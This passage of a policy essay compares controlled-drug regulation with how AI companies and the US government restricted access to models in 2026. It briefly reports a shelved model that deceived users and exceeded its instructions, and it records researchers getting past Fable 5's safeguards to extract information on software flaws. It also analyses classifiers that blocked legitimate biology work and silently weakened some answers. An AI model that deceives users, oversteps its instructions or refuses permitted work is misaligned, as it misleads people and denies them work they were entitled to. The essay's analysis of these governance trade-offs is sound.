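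OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is only partly relevant to misuse. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product for honest customers, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. It is harder for a company to restrict a model that works well and that customers want, but that a small number of them would use to hurt other people. The restrictions on Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber are better evidence of how companies handle that case, but they don't show what the companies would do if a rival sold an equally capable model without restrictions.

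### Remedies from the drug record

Van Zee (2009), in *The promotion and marketing of oxycontin*, argues that overpromoting controlled drugs poses different risks from overpromoting other drugs, and recommends changing how companies market controlled drugs and strengthening the FDA's oversight. At the time of the GAO's report, the American guidelines on drug marketing were voluntary and did not distinguish controlled drugs from others. Canada's health ministry also relied on voluntary compliance in June 2018, when it asked opioid makers to stop promoting their products to health professionals, according to *A comparison of educational events for physicians and nurses in Australia*.

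The triplicate study suggests that less promotion can save many lives, although it measured the effect of a company's choice of markets rather than a legal limit. An AI developer could take modest equivalent steps, such as paying no commission on sales of restricted models and giving no trial credits for them until it has verified the customer. It could also publish its evidence for any claim that its safeguards work. Defenders could still get access. If companies had to submit their claims to a regulator, the regulator would need enough staff to read them, as the 20-month wait for Purdue's second video shows.

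Separating the seller from the gatekeeper has a mixed record. Doctors were formally independent of Purdue, but the company reached them through sales visits, speaking fees and even the software they used. Separation is likely to work only if the seller can't pay the gatekeeper. The fast-acting fentanyl programme let manufacturers run the checks themselves, and that worked no better.

An outside body could verify security researchers or biologists on behalf of all AI developers, for a flat fee regardless of how many people it approved. The developers would still have to monitor use, and they would still have an incentive to overlook what a profitable customer does after approval.

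Outside audits address that problem more directly. For about ten years Purdue assured the DEA that its anti-diversion programme worked, and the agency could not have tested that claim from the assurances alone. With triplicate forms, the state received a copy of each prescription without relying on the manufacturer. An auditor of an AI access programme would similarly need the original records, including applications, safety alerts and the reasons for each decision. The auditor could then check whether large customers were approved on weaker evidence than small ones, how long accounts stayed open after a serious alert, and whether sales staff had ever overruled the people responsible for safety.

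## Who bears the cost of restriction, and who decides

A gatekeeper that profits from wider use may approve too many people, while one that is blamed only for misuse may refuse too many, denying access to patients, researchers and customers who did nothing wrong.

### Pain patients after the 2016 guideline

In March 2016 the CDC published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised family doctors to avoid raising a daily dose to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine or more, or to justify the decision carefully. The guideline was voluntary, but states, insurers and pharmacy chains turned that dose into a limit, and some doctors applied it to people who had taken higher doses for years.

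Mark and Parish (2019) studied 494 Medicaid patients in Vermont who came off high-dose opioids, some of them before the guideline. Half went from their usual dose to nothing within a day, and 49 per cent had an opioid-related hospital admission or emergency visit.

*Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021) followed 113,618 patients on long-term opioids. After a doctor began reducing the dose, patients had 9.3 overdose or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 otherwise. They had 7.6 mental health crises per 100 person-years, compared with 3.3 otherwise.

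Doctors may cut a dose because a patient is already in trouble, which would make the cut look more harmful than it was. Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this bias by leaving out patients with signs of opioid misuse and analysing the records as if they came from a trial. They found a much smaller difference. Over 11 months, 1.10 per cent of patients on a reducing dose had an overdose or suicide event, compared with 0.96 per cent of those on a stable dose. The policy was meant to prevent overdoses, yet the difference still amounts to roughly 150 extra events per 100,000 patients.

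In April 2019 the FDA warned of severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide among patients who had suddenly stopped taking opioids, and required new labels. That month, the people who wrote the CDC's 2016 opioid prescribing guideline said others were misapplying it. In 2022 the CDC removed the dose thresholds from its recommendations and advised against stopping opioids abruptly unless the patient's life was in danger. The correction took more than six years, and it could not by itself repeal state laws or insurers' rules based on the first version.

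### Clozapine and Schedule I research

Clozapine often helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, and it reduces suicidal behaviour. It can also cause a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Under its REMS, doctors had to enrol each patient and report blood tests, weekly at first and eventually monthly, before a pharmacist could supply the drug. Myles and colleagues (2018) estimated from earlier studies that 0.9 per cent of patients develop the severe form of this shortage and 0.013 per cent die of it. The risk is negligible after about a year, but patients who had been stable for decades still needed the paperwork. A missing form could interrupt their treatment and bring the psychosis back.

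In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that documenting blood test results was unnecessary for the safe use of clozapine. The agency ended the drug's REMS, the safety program that required the documentation, in June 2025, saying it expected access to improve. It still recommends the blood tests, which are probably one reason so few patients die, but a missing form no longer stops the prescription.

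Schedule I slows research in a similar way. Researchers need a DEA registration for the substance, secure storage and often approval from several agencies. For about 50 years, those studying cannabis also had to get it from one federally contracted farm at the University of Mississippi. The FDA cleared a trial of smoked cannabis for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder in 2011, but the first patient did not enrol until 2017. The trial found no clear advantage over a placebo. Veterans already using cannabis for the condition could have benefited from knowing this years earlier.

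### Why restrictions are easier to add than to remove

The DEA can put a substance in Schedule I within weeks, but petitions to reclassify one take years. Part of the reason is that the harm from a loose rule is easier to see than the harm from a strict one. An overdose has an identifiable victim and date, but nobody keeps a list of people who would have recovered on clozapine if their doctor had been willing to do the paperwork. Officials can therefore expect blame for the next death if they loosen a rule, but they are rarely blamed for leaving it alone.

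Restrictions also make it harder to gather the evidence needed to lift them. For example, a drug stays in Schedule I partly because it has no accepted medical use, but its Schedule I status hinders the research that could establish one.

In *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*, Willems expects something similar with AI. After an incident, each missed warning becomes an argument for collecting more information about users, and a company unsure of its liability may block a whole category of useful requests. But unlike the DEA, an AI company has a reason to loosen its restrictions, because the users it blocks are customers who can complain or leave.

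### Biology requests to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with a classifier that sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that this was deliberate. The company's tests had shown that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Users in other fields got the model sooner as a result, but biologists had to rely on the weaker model for nearly all their biology questions.

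In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. People could now ask about symptoms or laboratory results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology. The correction took two months, far less time than in any of the drug examples, but it helped the largest group of users first. Scientists, who had the most to gain from the model's improvements over its predecessors, had to wait for a verification programme.

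That programme began in September with a successor model, Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only a set of US organisations could use the model at first, while the company worked with the US government to add others in the US and abroad. A qualified laboratory in Kenya or Brazil therefore had to use a weaker model, whatever its credentials. Independent researchers are also at a disadvantage. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists requires a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution, though any researcher can apply for project credits. OpenAI's biology programme does not admit individuals.

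Strict safeguards can also make it harder for outside testers to check a company's claims about its model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days.

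A wrongly blocked user has little recourse. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic tells users to send feedback, which helps it improve the classifier, but doesn't promise a decision on their case. It also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model answers. This is meant to discourage organised attacks on its safeguards, but legitimate biologists can be charged too.

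Biologists could see that they had been refused, but Fortune (2026) reported that users got no notice when Fable 5 weakened its answers to some requests about building AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03 per cent of traffic. Anthropic's help page now lists such requests among those that visibly switch to another model. The change matters even at that scale because users can't contest a restriction they don't know about.

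### The government restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for officials to examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, after the US government had helped test its safeguards. On the same day, the company gave a small group of defenders Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

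Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune (2026).

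On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own staff, inside or outside the United States, unless it had a licence. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

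The department's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said Anthropic had not taken their request seriously enough. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the letter gave no specific details and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found only minor, already known flaws.

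More than 100 security experts signed an open letter against the order. They argued that the bypass only let people review code for flaws, which defenders do every day, and that other models, including an open-weight Chinese one, could do the same. According to SC Media, Zack Korman, a critic of the letter, noted that most defenders would have no access to Mythos anyway because Anthropic itself restricted it. That is a reasonable point about Mythos, but anyone could use Fable until the order.

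OpenAI then came under the same pressure. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company agreed because this seemed the fastest route to a wide release. OpenAI objected to making the process a long-term default, arguing that this would keep the best tools from users, defenders and partners abroad.

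On the same day, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards. Mythos 5 presumably came back first because it had few enough users to list by name.

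Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so ordinary customers bear part of the burden of the settlement.

It is hard to judge whether the order made anyone safer. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Alex Stamos, who led the open letter, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no danger specific to Fable. The government may have had intelligence it couldn't share. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a report that an organisation had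 gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which one or how. If officials were right about that, they had a much better reason to act than a bypass that finds minor flaws.

The legal basis was also uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found it plausible that export law applied but thought Congress should set proper standards. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expressed more doubt, because someone who uses a hosted model never receives its weights or code.

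One advantage of hosted access, according to its supporters, is that the host can withdraw a dangerous model immediately. In June the government used that ability to take a model away from everyone, including hospitals and software maintainers. Nobody could have done this to a model people had already downloaded, so some customers may now prefer open-weight models.

### Company, regulator or profession

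The three obvious candidates to decide who gets a restricted ability have different weaknesses.

| | AI company | Government regulator | Licensed profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows its model and sees the requests, but may know little about the applicant's field | Can compare companies and use secret intelligence, if it has the staff | Knows the work and often the applicant |
| Accountability | Customers, investors and courts | Legislators and courts, if it records its reasons | Licensing boards and negligence suits |
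| Appeal | Feedback or a new application to the same company | Hearings and court review where a statute provides them | Another practitioner, or a complaint to the board |
| Likely favourites | Large customers | Political allies and firms with good contacts | Established institutions |

The risk of political favouritism was plain in June. Earlier in the year the government had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking as saying that the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix". A company can't appeal against a judgement of its attitude, though the remark doesn't prove that the order was retaliation.

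A major advantage of relying on a profession is that someone refused by one practitioner can ask another, but this helps less when every practitioner fears the same penalty. In a study by Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues (2019), callers posing as patients on long-term opioids telephoned 194 clinics in Michigan, and 79 said they would not prescribe opioids to them. Security testing also has no licensed profession on which rules for AI could rely. In biology, many US research institutions have biosafety committees that review certain genetic experiments. These could vouch for staff scientists, but not for someone working alone.

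The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the June system was in some ways worse than formal licensing, which Cato also opposes. The FDA at least has to follow a law and decide on technical grounds. In June, outsiders didn't know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. Cato fears that officials could use any convenient power to punish a company they dislike. But it also thinks an AI version of the FDA would be open to industry influence and political pressure.

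Testimony a few weeks later supported part of this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require one to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary framework. That threat means the framework is not really voluntary.

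Rasser (2026) gives the best answer to Cato's fear of a regulator in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Under the informal system, one company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown of another company's models, without published findings. Rasser argues that this already amounts to the capture that critics fear from a regulator. He proposes instead an agency created by statute, with fixed terms for its leaders and multiple outside evaluators. It would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and 30 days to publish a written decision, and its orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines. Its remedies would range from a patch for a narrow bypass to an emergency order for an acute threat, and courts could review them.

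This argument is persuasive about procedure. Cato itself wants Congress to write a law with clear limits, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Whether the agency could do the work is less clear. Rasser says CAISI, the office he would build on, has roughly 30 staff. An understaffed agency with a veto over every leading model could delay releases or end up relying on the companies' own tests.

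### What an AI scheduling decision would need

The Controlled Substances Act offers a starting point for a formal decision process. The DEA must accept health officials' scientific findings, then weigh eight factors listed in the Act, such as a drug's potential for abuse and its risk to public health. Anyone affected can petition for a change and challenge a final decision in court. By contrast, in June four members of Congress from both parties had to write to the Commerce Department to ask who could restore access to the Anthropic models and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

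An AI version would work better if it classified abilities rather than models, since several models can usually do the same thing. Published criteria could cover the worst plausible harm, how ready defenders are, how much the restriction would hinder legitimate users, and how much the ability adds to what people can already get. That last criterion would have been central in June. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses, and one of its four proposed measures is how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools. That measure is sensible, but someone other than the developers should do the scoring.

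The restriction should also have an end date. In a hypothetical case, a restriction costs legitimate users $4 million a month and prevents $10 million of harm a month for the first six months. An open-weight model then catches up, and the restriction prevents only $1 million of harm a month, which is less than it costs users.

| Period | Harm prevented | Cost to legitimate users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
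| First 6 months | $60 million | $24 million | $36 million |
| Next 18 months | $18 million | $72 million | −$54 million |
| Whole 2 years | $78 million | $96 million | −$18 million |

The restriction was right when it began and did net harm only because it stayed in place. A petition process like the DEA's leaves the excluded users to prove that a restriction has become harmful. If the restriction expired after six months, the regulator would have to justify renewing it with fresh evidence. To do so honestly, it would need companies to report how many legitimate requests they block, which are otherwise easy to overlook.

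Some of the evidence would be too dangerous to publish because it would explain how to misuse the model. The regulator could still publish its criteria, its decision and a summary, and let judges or cleared reviewers read the rest. The members of Congress offered to hold a classified discussion for this reason.

Individual users need a quicker remedy than a petition to reclassify a capability. A scientist who is refused an account should at least get a written reason, a deadline and a reviewer who doesn't work for the company.

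For hosted models, a regulator could loosen a restriction in stages, first for verified users, then for everyone, and allow release of the weights last. The host can reverse the first two steps if misuse rises, which makes a cautious trial much less risky than permanent release. But if an ability could help start an epidemic, one misuser during the trial could do irreversible harm, so the regulator would need convincing evidence from testers and verified laboratories before opening it to the public at all.
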